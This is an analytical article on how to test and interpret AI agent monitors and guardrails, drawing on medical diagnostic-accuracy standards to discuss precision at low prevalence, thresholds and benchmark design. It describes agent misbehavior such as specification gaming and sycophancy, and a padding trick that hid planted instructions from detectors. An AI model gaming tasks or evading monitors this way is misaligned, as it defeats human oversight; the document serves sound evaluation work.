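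Laubrock (2026), in *Represented but misread*, asked small open models whether German texts were written by a human or an AI, after telling them that either 20% or 80% of the texts were AI-written. The higher figure lowered the models' threshold for answering "AI" in 48 of 72 comparisons. In the other 24, the model gave nearly every text the same answer at both rates. The models' ability to tell the texts apart changed only slightly and in no consistent direction, much as in people. An ideal judge would put the odds that a text was AI-written 16 times higher at the 80% rate than at the 20% rate. Measured in log odds, five of the six models that had been trained as assistants shifted 1.3 to 3.9 times as much as the ideal judge would.

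*Class Imbalance and Batch Effects in LLM-Based Screening for Systematic Reviews* (Hida, Ribeiro and Hida, 2026) found a much smaller effect. Two models screened papers for five literature reviews, in which between 2.9% and 53% of the papers were relevant. When the models judged papers one at a time, at most 2.3% of Llama 3.3 70B's decisions and 6.3% of GPT-5 mini's changed if they were told the true share, and there was no evidence that the decisions improved. The tasks may explain the difference from Laubrock's result, because Laubrock's models were close to guessing and a stated rate should matter most when the evidence in the case itself is weak.

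Judging papers in batches of 20 had a larger effect, changing between 5.6% and 26.7% of Llama's decisions, depending on the review. In the four reviews with few relevant papers, Llama accepted more papers than when it judged them singly, which is the opposite of the human low-prevalence effect. In the balanced review, it accepted 25 percentage points fewer. This pattern is consistent with a bias toward accepting a moderate number of papers in every batch. In the review with 2.9% relevant papers, the acceptance rate rose by 7.8 points, so most of the additional acceptances must have been wrong. GPT-5 mini's acceptance rate didn't shift consistently in either direction in the low-prevalence reviews, so Llama's pattern doesn't hold for all models.

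An AI judge's previous verdict can also affect its next one. In *Trustworthy Method Comparison with AI Judges* (2026), Gemini 2.5 Flash rated 30 research proposals in 200 random orders. It accepted 73.0% of proposals that came right after a rejection and 66.6% that came right after an acceptance. Temkit (2026), in *AMEL*, found that earlier turns in a conversation moved models' judgments by about five points on average, and by more when the model was uncertain. The shift was the same after five turns as after 50, unlike the steady decline among Anthropic's testers. Temkit's simplest remedy is to start a new conversation for each case.

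A monitor that reads a long session in pieces, or many sessions in one prompt, could have similar problems. Developers can check by mixing the same attacks into two streams, one with 50% harmful sessions and one with 1%. A language model can read thousands of extra harmless sessions overnight, whereas Evans and colleagues couldn't ask radiologists to read that many extra normal mammograms in a laboratory.

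## Can a score from a balanced test be converted to real conditions?

For a monitor that judges each session separately, recall and the false positive rate on a balanced test are a sensible starting point for predicting precision in real use, as long as the tested cases resemble the real ones.

### Why testers balance and pair their cases

Balanced tests need far fewer cases to measure recall than random samples of real sessions do, because few real sessions contain attacks. Half of AutoMonitor-Bench's 3,010 cases contain misbehavior, which is enough to measure a miss rate of 15% to within about two percentage points.

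Pairing each harmful case with a similar harmless one tests what the monitor is reacting to. Suppose the harmful cases in a test are all unauthorized deletions and the harmless ones are all document summaries. A monitor that flags every deletion would get a perfect score. If each unauthorized deletion is instead paired with one the user requested, the same monitor flags both, so its false positive rate equals its recall.

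Yang and colleagues built their pairs in three categories:

- Safety and permission violations (586 pairs): a harmful and an acceptable answer to the same request, or insecure and secure code for the same programming task.
- Sycophancy and bias (481 pairs): questions with known answers, combined with misleading cues such as "I am certain that the answer is D". They kept a case only if the same model answered correctly without the cue and switched to the wrong answer with it.
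- Specification gaming (438 pairs): tasks that tempt a model to cheat, for example by mentioning that the grader trusts the model's own report on whether tests passed. In the harmless twin, the model does the task properly anyway.

Miss rates across the 22 models ranged from under 10% to about 70%. Gemini-2.5-Flash was among the best, but its results varied by category:

| Category | Misbehaving solutions flagged | Harmless twins flagged | Difference |
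| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Safety and permission violations | 94% | 40% | 54 points |
| Sycophancy and bias | 76% | 18% | 58 points |
| Specification gaming | 79% | 55% | 24 points |

The monitor caught 79% of specification gaming, but it also flagged more than half of the honest solutions to the same tasks, so it was probably reacting largely to the temptation in the task. Asking it to quote evidence for its verdict didn't help it distinguish misbehavior from matched honest behavior. Its overall miss rate fell from 15% to 7%, but its false positive rate rose from 36% to 58%, so the likelihood ratio of a flag fell from 2.4 to 1.6.

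*Beyond Suspicious Steps* (2026) applies pairing to whole agent sessions. The two sessions in each of its 108 pairs share the same task, starting environment and first steps, and differ only from the point where one starts to go wrong. The harmful and harmless groups each contain 531 steps in total, so a monitor can't do well just by flagging long sessions.

### The same operation with and without permission

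*Same Operation, Different Permission* (Jing, Chen and colleagues, 2026) tests guardrails, which are monitors that can block actions. Each of its 50 scenarios has two lawful and two forbidden versions. The operation, including the amount and recipient, is the same in all four, and only the evidence about permission changes. For example, a refund might be lawful while an employee's delegated authority is active and forbidden after someone revokes it. Three annotators with security experience independently labeled all 200 versions and agreed on 186.

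Forty scenarios formed the test set, giving 80 forbidden and 80 lawful requests:

| Guardrail | Forbidden requests allowed | Lawful requests blocked |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Qwen3.5-27B | 0 | 0 |
| GPT-OSS Safeguard | 0 | 0 |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 6 | 15 |
| NeMo self-check | 14 | 8 |
| Granite Guardian | 17 | 11 |
| PolicyGuard | 47 | 34 |
| Nemotron | 58 | 4 |
| Qwen3Guard | 72 | 0 |

Qwen3Guard looks for harmful content and has no rules about permission, so it let nearly everything through.

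The results on lawful requests also revealed a fault that recall alone would have hidden. When Jing and colleagues asked Qwen3.5-9B for a structured review with reasons, the guardrail blocked all 80 forbidden requests, a recall of 100%. But the model had correctly rejected only 22 of them. Its answers to the other 58 were in the wrong format, and the software blocks any request without a readable answer. Only ten of the 80 lawful requests went ahead. When the software forced the model to use the right format, 71 lawful requests went ahead and recall stayed at 100%.

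Jing and colleagues also tested three of the models on 1,215 requests (448 forbidden and 767 lawful) from public examples for two access-control systems. Qwen3.5-27B approved one forbidden request and denied ten lawful ones. Safeguard, which had made no mistakes on the first test, denied 174 lawful requests (23%).

### Converting the score in three steps

1. Estimate recall for each kind of harmful case and the false positive rate for each kind of harmless case.
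2. Average these rates, weighting each kind by its expected share in real use. Harmful and harmless cases need separate weights.
3. Put the two averages into the precision formula with the expected prevalence.

Suppose a company wants to use Gemini-2.5-Flash as a monitor. It expects 60% of misbehavior to be specification gaming, with 20% in each of the other categories. It expects 60% of harmless sessions to resemble the harmless twins in the sycophancy category, with 20% resembling each of the others. The averages are:

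recall = 0.2 × 94% + 0.2 × 76% + 0.6 × 79% = 81%

false positive rate = 0.2 × 40% + 0.6 × 18% + 0.2 × 55% = 30%

At 2% prevalence, 10,000 sessions include 200 harmful ones. The monitor flags about 163 of them and 2,920 harmless sessions, so its precision is 5.3%. At 0.1% prevalence, it flags eight of the ten harmful sessions and about 2,980 harmless ones, which lowers its precision to 0.27%.

The company's weights are guesses, so it should try others:

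| Harmful cases | Harmless cases | Recall | False positive rate | Precision at 50% | Precision at 2% | Precision at 0.1% |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Benchmark's mix | Benchmark's mix | 84% | 37% | 69% | 4.4% | 0.22% |
| Company's guess | Company's guess | 81% | 30% | 73% | 5.3% | 0.27% |
| All safety | All sycophancy | 94% | 18% | 84% | 9.6% | 0.52% |
| All sycophancy | All gaming | 76% | 55% | 58% | 2.7% | 0.14% |

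(The rates in the first row differ by a point from the published overall figures of 85% and 36%.)

At low prevalence, the most favorable mix gives between three and four times the precision of the least favorable one. Most of this difference comes from the mix of harmless cases, which the company could roughly estimate by reading a few hundred ordinary sessions. It has no similar sample of attacks, so it can only give a range for recall.

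The same conversion can help a developer choose between guardrails. On the access-control requests, adding Safeguard as a second reviewer after Qwen3.5-27B prevented the one wrong approval but blocked 171 more lawful requests. By Jing and colleagues' formula, the second reviewer is worthwhile only if a wrong approval does about 4,900 times as much harm as a wrong denial at 2% prevalence, or about 100,000 times as much at 0.1%. These ratios are very uncertain because they rest on a single wrong approval, and Jing and colleagues note that applying the error rates to another deployment is an assumption.

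### Kinds of cases that nobody tested

Weighting can correct the proportions only of the kinds of cases a test includes. AutoMonitor-Bench has no separate category for routine work, and many of its harmless cases involve a harmful request or a temptation to cheat. Suppose 95% of a company's harmless sessions are routine and Gemini-2.5-Flash flags 1% of those. If the rest resemble the benchmark's harmless cases, the overall false positive rate is 2.8% and precision at 2% prevalence is 38%, compared with 4.4% if all harmless sessions resembled the benchmark's. If it flags 5% of routine sessions, precision is 21%. The benchmark doesn't measure the false positive rate on routine sessions, so the company has to run the monitor on such sessions to find it.

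Recall becomes unreliable in the same way when the test leaves out some kinds of attack. Yang and colleagues trained a small model, Qwen3-4B, to recognize insecure code. Its miss rate on insecure code fell from 59% to zero, with a false positive rate of 3%, but its miss rate on specification gaming in coding tasks rose from 49% to 86%. A developer who tested it only on insecure code would report 100% recall, but recall would be 74% if 30% of the real misbehavior were specification gaming and the rest were insecure code.

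A developer can at least calculate the worst and best cases. If a monitor catches 84% of attacks of the tested kinds, and 20% of real attacks are of other kinds, its overall recall is between 67% and 87%. For harmless sessions, even a small untested share matters. If the monitor flags 0.5% of harmless sessions of the tested kinds, and 5% of harmless sessions are of other kinds, its false positive rate is between 0.5% and 5.5%. With a recall of 84%, its precision at 2% prevalence is then between 24% and 78%.

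### The label-shift assumption

Changing only the prevalence in the formula assumes that within each class, harmful and harmless, the monitor's scores have the same distribution in the test as in real use. This holds if the cases within each class are the same and only the share of each class differs, which statisticians call label shift or prior probability shift. *Binary Quantification and Dataset Shift* (2023) explains that recall and false positive rates estimated on the original data remain good estimates under label shift. *Preventing dataset shift from breaking machine-learning biomarkers* (2021) gives the example of a disease that becomes more or less common but still appears in the same way. With case weights, the mix of kinds of cases can also change, as long as the scores within each kind don't.

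Methods that estimate prevalence from unlabeled data, such as the Rogan-Gladen formula and the one in *Label Shift Estimation With Incremental Prior Update* (2026), also rely on this assumption.

An impossible estimate, such as a negative prevalence, suggests that the assumption is false. For Gemini-2.5-Flash, the estimate is impossible if the monitor flags less than 36% or more than 85% of sessions. If it flagged 5% of a company's sessions, the company's harmless sessions could not be like the benchmark's. Weighting the benchmark's categories differently wouldn't explain the 5% either, since the monitor flagged at least 18% of the harmless cases in every category. A flag rate between 36% and 85% is only weak evidence for the assumption, because many combinations of errors could produce it.

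Several ordinary changes break the assumption:

- **New tools.** In Abbasi and colleagues' test with hidden tool names, the combined classifier's false positive rate rose from 19% to 66%. Even if it had then caught every hijack, its precision at 2% prevalence would have been only 3%. The recurrent network ranked sessions worse than the combined classifier once roughly half of the calls involved unfamiliar tools.
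- **New attacks.** Abbasi and colleagues added 1,200 characters of padding to the planted instructions in each attacked session. The combined classifier's recall fell from 77% to 3%, and the recurrent network's fell from 68% to zero, because both had learned that attacked sessions contain short tool results. They didn't check whether agents would still obey the padded instructions.
- **A new agent.** Dubey (2026), in *Real-Time Detection and Repair of LLM Agent Failures*, built a monitor that learns what an agent's healthy runs look like and flags departures such as loops and repeated tool errors. After calibration on an agent running Qwen2.5 7B, the monitor flagged 75% of healthy runs by an agent running Llama 3.1 8B, with an AUROC of 0.527. The tasks, the tools and the plan for causing failures were the same. Recalibrating the monitor on the new agent raised the AUROC to 0.885.

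### No false positives in 600 harmless sessions

Even if label shift holds perfectly, a test may be too small to show how the monitor would perform at low prevalence. Abbasi and colleagues' text classifier flagged none of the 600 ordinary sessions in their test set. By the rule of three, its actual false positive rate on such sessions could still be as high as 0.5%.

Suppose a monitor with 90% recall has this result. At 0.1% prevalence, 10,000 sessions would include ten attacks, and the monitor would catch nine. It could also raise up to 50 false alerts, so its precision could be as low as 15%, even though its precision on the test was 100%.

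| Harmless sessions tested, none flagged | Highest plausible false positive rate | Lowest precision at 2% | Lowest precision at 0.1% |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 80 | 3.7% | 33% | 2.4% |
| 600 | 0.5% | 79% | 15% |
| 3,000 | 0.1% | 95% | 47% |
| 30,000 | 0.01% | 99% | 90% |

The first row applies to the two guardrails that scored perfectly on Jing and colleagues' 80 lawful requests. Their true limit is probably worse, because the 80 requests come from only 40 scenarios and so are not independent.

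A test that finds only a few false positives leaves just as much uncertainty. If a monitor flags three of 600 harmless sessions, the 95% interval for its false positive rate is about 0.1% to 1.5%. With 90% recall, its precision at 0.1% prevalence is then between 6% and 47%. Sampling error hardly matters for Gemini-2.5-Flash on AutoMonitor-Bench, since its false positive rate is 36%, give or take two or three points. The uncertainty in precision depends on the relative error in the false positive rate, so monitors with the lowest false positive rates need the largest tests.

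Splitting the harmless cases into kinds makes each estimate less certain. The text classifier also flagged none of 225 hard negatives, but that only puts an upper limit of 1.3% on its estimated false positive rate for them. A company whose harmless sessions are mostly hard negatives would have to use this weaker limit.

A balanced test is therefore an inefficient way to estimate precision at low prevalence. If a tester can run 3,600 cases and the monitor's true recall is 90%, a balanced test with 1,800 attacks and 1,800 harmless sessions would measure recall to within 1.4 points. Even if the monitor flagged none of the harmless sessions, the test could show only that the false positive rate is at most 0.17%. Using 600 attacks and 3,000 harmless sessions instead would measure recall to within about 2.4 points, but could lower the limit on the false positive rate to about 0.1%.

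### Resetting the threshold on local traffic

A team can set its own threshold instead of using the benchmark's. It runs the monitor on recent sessions and picks the score that flags as many sessions as its reviewers can handle, for instance 50 out of 10,000. This requires no labels and keeps the workload predictable as long as the traffic stays the same.

To limit the false positive rate itself, the team needs enough harmless sessions. Gao (2026), in *From Probe Scores to Alarm Policies*, calculates that it takes at least 59 independent ones to be 95% confident that a threshold flags no more than 5% of harmless sessions. A threshold set at the highest of the 59 scores is too low only if all 59 sessions come from the lowest-scoring 95%, which has a probability of 0.95⁵⁹, or just under 5%. The same calculation gives 299 sessions for a 1% limit and 2,995 for a 0.1% limit. One of Gao's experiments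 had only 23 harmless cases, too few even for a 10% limit, so the procedure set no threshold.

A threshold can also fail on new cases. Gao tested monitors that read a language model's activations, the numbers it computes while running, to predict whether an agent would follow planted instructions in AgentDojo. Two thresholds intended to give 10% false alarms gave 18.7% and 20.0% on the test cases. At a threshold intended to give 5%, one monitor caught none of the 38 successful attacks, despite an AUROC of 0.92. Dubey found that a monitor ranked another project's agent runs fairly well, with an AUROC of 0.745, but caught only 4.8% of the failures at a threshold intended to give 5% false alarms.

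Resetting the threshold can't improve how a detector ranks sessions. The combined classifier trained on AgentDrift ranked AgentDojo sessions no better than chance, so a new threshold would only change how many sessions it flags. Reducing the number of alerts can also greatly reduce recall. Abbasi and colleagues reset the thresholds for types of work that their detectors had not seen in training, using 200 unlabeled sessions to restore the original alert rate. The combined classifier's average false positive rate fell from more than 50% for each type of work to between 22% and 31%, but the recurrent network's recall fell to between 12% and 27%.

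A fixed number of alerts also limits recall. If the threshold flags 0.1% of sessions and 0.2% of sessions are attacks, the monitor misses at least half of the attacks even if it ranks every session perfectly. The team could not detect this from the alert count, which would look normal. To measure how a new threshold affects recall, the team has to run known attacks through the monitor, preferably ones that use the team's own agents and tools.

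## What would medical reporting standards require of a monitor test?

To estimate a monitor's accuracy in real use from its test score, a team needs facts that many published tests leave out, such as how many hard negatives the test included and how the testers set the threshold. Medical journals have had a checklist of such facts since 2003.

### STARD and QUADAS

The checklist is called STARD (Standards for Reporting Diagnostic Accuracy). *STARD 2015* (Bossuyt, Reitsma and colleagues, 2015) revised it and extended it to 30 items, from a paper's title to its funding. One reason the paper gives for having a checklist is that sensitivity and specificity vary with how patients present and which tests they have already had, so readers need to know who the patients were.

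STARD covers what a paper reports, while QUADAS (Quality Assessment of Diagnostic Accuracy Studies) helps reviewers decide how far to trust the results. The second version, described on the University of Bristol's *QUADAS-2* page, covers how the researchers selected patients, ran the test, established who had the disease, and accounted for everyone in the study. In each area, reviewers answer questions such as "Was a case-control design avoided?" and rate the risk of bias as high, low or unclear. They rate applicability separately, because a well-run study may still have the wrong patients for the reviewers' purpose. Similarly, an unbiased test of a monitor on email agents may be a poor guide to its accuracy on coding agents.

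The University of Bristol now recommends QUADAS-3, which came out in February 2026. In *QUADAS-3* (Whiting, Tomlinson and colleagues, 2026), reviewers first describe the ideal trial for their question and then compare the real study with it. They rate each accuracy estimate separately instead of rating the study as a whole. Separate ratings would suit auto mode, whose false positive rate and miss rate come from different cases.

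STARD also has a version for tests that use AI, which Sounderajah, Guni and colleagues (2025) published in *The STARD-AI reporting guideline for diagnostic accuracy studies using artificial intelligence*. Its protocol, *Developing a reporting guideline for artificial intelligence-centred diagnostic test accuracy studies*, said that much of the evidence for diagnostic algorithms had appeared without any AI-specific guideline, which made studies hard to judge and compare. *Mapping and Quality Appraisal of Artificial Intelligence Preferential Reporting Checklists*, a review of such guidelines, says that the extra items make STARD-AI long enough to put people off, and that AI may change faster than the checklist does.

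### One group of patients or two

In the most informative design, researchers enroll every patient who arrives with a suspected disease during a fixed period, before anyone knows who has it. Every patient gets both the new test and the reference standard. In a case-control or "two-gate" design, researchers collect people already known to have the disease from one place and healthy people from another.

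Even with a single group, results depend on whether the researchers enrolled every patient or chose among them. Pavlou, Kurtz and Song (2021), in *Diagnostic Accuracy Studies in Radiology*, compare studies of ultrasound for blood clots in the leg. One study that enrolled consecutive patients found 70% sensitivity and 89% specificity. Studies that didn't enroll consecutive patients found 100% sensitivity and 92% to 100% specificity, possibly because they left out complicated patients or ambiguous results.

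A two-gate study also can't measure precision directly. *Advantages of the nested case-control design in diagnostic research* explains that this is because the cases and controls come from a population of unknown size. If researchers know the size, they can scale the controls back up, just as a team can scale up the misses it finds in a random check of unflagged sessions. A company that counts its sessions could sample harmless ones and scale them up the same way. Synthetic attacks don't come from that population, so a test that uses them also needs a separate estimate of prevalence.

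Reviewers usually rate two-gate studies at high risk of bias. *The diagnostic accuracy of serological tests for Lyme borreliosis in Europe* gave all 57 of its case-control studies that rating because the design leaves out patients who are hard to diagnose. *Biomarkers in Gastric Cancer* rated 8 of 17 studies at high risk of bias in patient selection, almost always for this reason. One of them used hospital staff at occupational health checks as its healthy controls, much as Anthropic used its own employees' tool calls.

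But sometimes a two-gate design is the only practical option. Hyde, Ukoumunne and colleagues used one to evaluate hearing tests for children starting school because hearing loss was so rare (abstract in *Methods for Evaluating Medical Tests and Biomarkers*, a collection from a 2016 conference). Tests of agent monitors have the same problem. If one tool call in 1,000 is dangerous, finding 52 dangerous calls in a single series means labeling about 52,000 calls, which would take almost 8,700 hours at ten minutes each.

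### The checklist translated for agent monitors

These are the STARD items that matter most for a monitor:

| What STARD asks for | What a monitor test would report |
| --- | --- |
| Intended use of the test | Whether the monitor blocks actions, alerts a reviewer or filters sessions for a second check |
| Eligibility, setting and dates | Which agents, tools and tasks the sessions come from, when they ran, and which sessions the testers excluded |
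| Sampling | Whether the testers took every session from a period, a random sample or a hand-picked set |
| Enough detail to repeat the test | The monitor's model, version, instructions and input |
| Reference standard | Who or what decided that a session was harmful, and whether they had seen the monitor's verdict |
| Prespecified thresholds | When the testers chose the threshold, and on which data |
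| Missing and indeterminate results | How many refusals, timeouts and unreadable answers there were, and how the testers counted them |
| Flow diagram | The number of sessions at each stage, from collection to scoring |
| Severity of disease | The number of blatant and subtle attacks |
| Alternative diagnoses | The number of routine sessions, hard negatives and failed attacks |
| Cross tabulation | True positives, false positives, true negatives and false negatives |
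| Confidence intervals | Intervals that allow for related cases, such as several actions from one session |

"Alternative diagnoses" are the other illnesses of people who don't have the disease. A pneumonia test looks more accurate if the people without pneumonia are healthy than if they have bronchitis. Hard negatives, benign cases that resemble misbehavior, likewise make a monitor look less accurate. Studies following STARD need only report the number of cases of each kind, but a team that wants to reweight the results also needs the recall for each kind of attack and the false positive rate for each kind of benign case.

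The reference standard should also be independent of the test. In the Lyme disease review, the most common problem was that researchers used blood test results to decide who had the disease and then evaluated blood tests against that decision. This problem, called incorporation bias, would also arise if testers used a monitor's explanations to help label the sessions it is tested on.

Indeterminate results can matter as much as errors. Pavlou and colleagues recommend counting each one as a miss if the patient is sick and as a false positive if the patient is healthy. They cite an analysis of heart scans in which this rule gave an AUROC of 0.93, while more lenient ways of handling unreadable sections gave 0.96 to 0.99.

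### QUADAS and police drug tests

QUADAS has also been useful outside medicine. In the United States, specially trained police officers examine drivers and judge whether drugs have impaired them. *The methodological quality of three foundational law enforcement drug influence evaluation validation studies* (Kane, 2013) applied the original QUADAS to three studies that courts commonly hear as evidence of the officers' accuracy. One study got favorable answers to five of the 14 questions, and the other two each got a favorable answer to only one.

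Compton reported that when officers said a driver had taken drugs other than alcohol, blood tests found some in 94% of cases. But other officers had already arrested these drivers, and 72% of them had more than one drug in their blood. Someone who said "drugs" every time would therefore have been right at least 72% of the time. The 94% also includes cases in which the officer named the wrong type of drug but the laboratory found another. In Adler's study, laboratory results supported 83.5% of decisions, but officers predicted the results correctly for only 43% of drivers.

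The officers may not have relied on the examination either. Adler recorded 434 confessions and 682 drug predictions, so up to 64% of the predictions could have followed a confession. A monitor has a similar advantage when an agent's notes mention its secret "side task". Compton also counted naming the wrong drug as a success. Similarly, a test that scores whole sessions credits a monitor for flagging a harmless step in a session that contains an attack.

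Kane's ratings show that these studies can't establish how accurate the officers are, not that the officers are inaccurate. The ratings are also one person's judgment. In *Evaluation of QUADAS, a tool for the quality assessment of diagnostic accuracy studies* (Whiting, Weswood and colleagues, 2006), three reviewers rated 30 papers, and each agreed with the final consensus on 85% to 91% of the answers. A single reviewer might therefore get one or two of the 14 questions wrong, which wouldn't change the overall conclusion here.

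### Auto mode and AutoMonitor-Bench

The same items show what a reader can and can't learn from two published monitor tests, Anthropic's March 2026 report on auto mode and AutoMonitor-Bench by Yang and colleagues:

| Item | Auto mode | AutoMonitor-Bench |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Intended use | Stated: a substitute for approval prompts | A general comparison of 22 models as monitors |
| Sampling | Partly stated: 52 hand-picked actions, 1,000 generated leaks, and 10,000 employee tool calls chosen in an unstated way | Stated: 1,505 pairs that the researchers built and filtered |
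| Kinds of harmful case | Separate miss rates for real overreach and generated leaks, with no breakdown of either | Separate miss rates for three categories |
| Kinds of harmless case | Omitted: one false positive rate for all calls | Separate rates for three categories, but no category for routine work |
| Reference standard | Stated for the 52 actions, omitted for the 10,000 calls | Stated, with different rules for different categories |
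| Threshold | Yes-or-no verdicts, with the first stage tuned on the 52 test actions | Yes-or-no verdicts |
| Confidence intervals | Omitted, but readers can calculate them from the number of cases | Readers can calculate them from the number of cases |

Anthropic's report is clearest about intended use. It recommends auto mode to people who would otherwise turn off all permission prompts, and says auto mode can't replace careful human review of high-stakes infrastructure. But the report doesn't give a separate miss rate for each cause of harm, so a reader can't tell, for example, how often the classifier would stop an agent that was following planted instructions.

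A flow diagram would also help, because many tool calls skip the classifier and Anthropic doesn't say whether the 10,000 calls include them. If they do, and only 37% of the calls reached the classifier (the share of shell commands in AgentLogs), then it blocked about 1.1% of the calls it judged, not 0.4%. Anthropic also doesn't say who or what flagged some of the 52 actions after the fact. If a similar classifier did, the test would have incorporation bias and the reported miss rate would be too low.

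Both tests collected harmful and harmless cases separately, so the design would count against both under QUADAS-2. But auto mode's reported false positive rate probably understates the rate on ambiguous work, while AutoMonitor-Bench's rates probably overstate the rate on routine work. A developer couldn't tell which way to adjust the figure from a rating of "high risk of bias", but could from a description of the cases.

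### Seven recommendations for testing detectors

Abbasi and colleagues end their October 2026 study of hijacked agents with seven recommendations. Some closely match the medical items, although they come from computer security and machine learning:

| Recommendation | Nearest medical item | What it adds |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1. Report AUROC, prevalence-weighted average precision, and precision at a fixed threshold, all with intervals | Accuracy estimates with intervals | Precision at stated prevalences, such as 1% to 10% |
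| 2. Describe the harmless cases behind every precision figure | Severity and alternative diagnoses | A false positive rate for each kind of harmless case and a recall for each attack pattern |
| 3. Report the share of tool calls that use familiar tools, and include a test with many new tools | None | The whole item |
| 4. Set thresholds without using test data | Prespecified thresholds | How the threshold performs on each test set, and training that prepares detectors for unknown tools |
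| 5. Include a simple text classifier, and alter the clues that an attacker controls | None | A check for giveaway wording and other shortcuts |
| 6. When testing on a second benchmark, also train and test detectors within that benchmark | Reference standard, for how testers label failed attacks | A way to tell whether poor results come from the transfer or from a task the detector can't do |
| 7. Test released monitors in the same way, including their own decision rule | Description of the test | The same scrutiny for monitors that need no training |

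Abbasi and colleagues call the third item tool coverage, the share of tool calls in the test that use a tool also found in the harmless training sessions. When they trained detectors on AgentDrift and tested them on AgentDojo, coverage was only 7.5%.

A test on new tasks may not include new tools. Abbasi and colleagues held out 35 AgentDrift tasks, but tool coverage stayed at 100% because tasks in a domain share the same tools. A classifier that only counted tool calls did about as well on the new tasks as on familiar ones (AUROCs of 0.79 and 0.78). Zavrak's classifier, which used tool names and other metadata, dropped 26 points on new tasks. Without coverage figures for both studies, a reader can't tell whether unfamiliar tools explain the difference.

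The closest medical equivalent is testing an imaging model on scans from another hospital, and medical researchers often skip that too. *Brain Tumor Segmentation and Grading on MRI Using Deep Learning* applied QUADAS-AI to 117 studies. Half were at high risk of bias on external validation, and 18% were at low risk.

The medical lists also cover things that the seven recommendations leave out, including how testers sampled the cases, whether the labelers had seen the monitor's verdict, and how testers handled missing answers. Missing answers can affect the results, as in the AlignmentCheck test, where Claude refused 174 times on AgentDojo. Treating each refusal as a flag counts against the monitor in a harmless session but in its favor in a hijacked one. Under the rule Pavlou and colleagues recommend, a refusal in a hijacked session would be a miss unless another step was flagged. If all 174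 refusals were in separate hijacked sessions with no other flag, recall would fall from 88% to 81%.

Under STARD, researchers should also report whether they registered their study in advance. Abbasi and colleagues recorded their plan for AlignmentCheck before running it. They predicted that, at 2% prevalence, the upper end of the interval for its precision would be below 50% on both benchmarks. They were right with Llama but wrong with Claude, whose interval on AgentDojo reached 59%. They say that most of their other analyses repeated work whose results they had already seen, so readers can tell which results could have proved them wrong.

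### Has STARD improved medical papers?

STARD has improved reporting only slightly. Bossuyt and colleagues cite an average gain of 1.4 reported items after the 2003 version (95% interval 0.7 to 2.2). *Adherence to the Standards for Reporting of Diagnostic Accuracy (STARD) 2015 Guidelines* found that 74 ultrasound studies reported an average of 19.7 of the 30 items. Only five included a statement that they had followed STARD.

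Two studies by the same team allow us to roughly compare requiring the checklist with encouraging it. The team scored papers from 2015 and 2019 on 29 of the items. The journal *Radiology* made reporting checklists mandatory in 2016, and its papers reported 2.2 more items on average in 2019 than in 2015 (Stahl, Tietz and colleagues, 2023, *Has the quality of reporting improved since it became mandatory*). *European Radiology* began encouraging authors to use STARD in 2017, and its average rose by 1.2 items, from 15.1 to 16.3 (Stahl, Tietz and colleagues, 2022, *Has the STARD statement improved the quality of reporting*). The gain was about one item larger under the mandatory rule, but with only 180 papers in total, that difference could be due to chance. Reporting may also have been improving anyway.

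The averages combine items with very different reporting rates. In *Radiology*, the share of papers with a flow diagram rose from 38% to 96%. But only 3 of the 27 papers from 2019 gave the cross tabulation, and only 6 explained how they had handled indeterminate results. An editor can overlook a missing explanation more easily than a missing diagram. Anyone who adopts a checklist for monitors might therefore do better to require a small table of counts than a statement that the paper follows the guideline.

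Neither study of radiology papers examined whether the research itself got better, or whether doctors made better decisions because of the improved reporting.

### Objections to a checklist for monitors

Unlike tumors, attackers can read about a monitor and change their methods, and STARD has no item for such adaptation. Abbasi and colleagues audited eleven evaluations, and only one, of an agent firewall called Praetor, included attackers who adapted to the defense. Their own study didn't include any.

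A checklist for monitor tests could require testers to report what the attackers knew and how many attempts they had. If each attempt has a 10% chance of getting past a monitor, and attempts are independent, an attacker with 20 tries has an 88% chance of succeeding at least once. If testers didn't let attackers adapt, the reported recall is best read as an upper limit on recall against attackers who do. Adaptation matters little for accidental overreach, since an agent that misunderstands a request isn't trying to evade the monitor.

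Most of the items can be reported without revealing attack details, which companies may have good reasons to keep secret. An attacker gains almost nothing from knowing how many harmless sessions were in the test, how the testers chose them, or how wide the confidence intervals are. Abbasi and colleagues published their finding that longer tool results could hide an attack from simple detectors, reasoning that attackers already control this length. They released no attack material beyond a description of the padding.

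Recall for each kind of attack is harder to publish safely, because it shows attackers which kinds to try. A company could give those figures to customers or an independent evaluator and publish only overall recall and the number of attacks of each kind. But outsiders then couldn't reweight recall for their own mix of attacks.

A complete report can also describe a poor test. *AI-guided additive scoring model for differential diagnosis of primary liver cancer* reports following the core principles of STARD-AI. The study compared 25 patients with one type of liver cancer to 25 with another. Even if a test identified all 25 patients of one type, its true miss rate for that type could be as high as 11%, and a half-and-half sample doesn't show how common each cancer is among a doctor's patients.

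But readers know about these weaknesses because the authors reported the group sizes. Similarly, Adler's headline figure was 83.5%, and Kane could point to the much less favorable 43% because Adler had reported that too.
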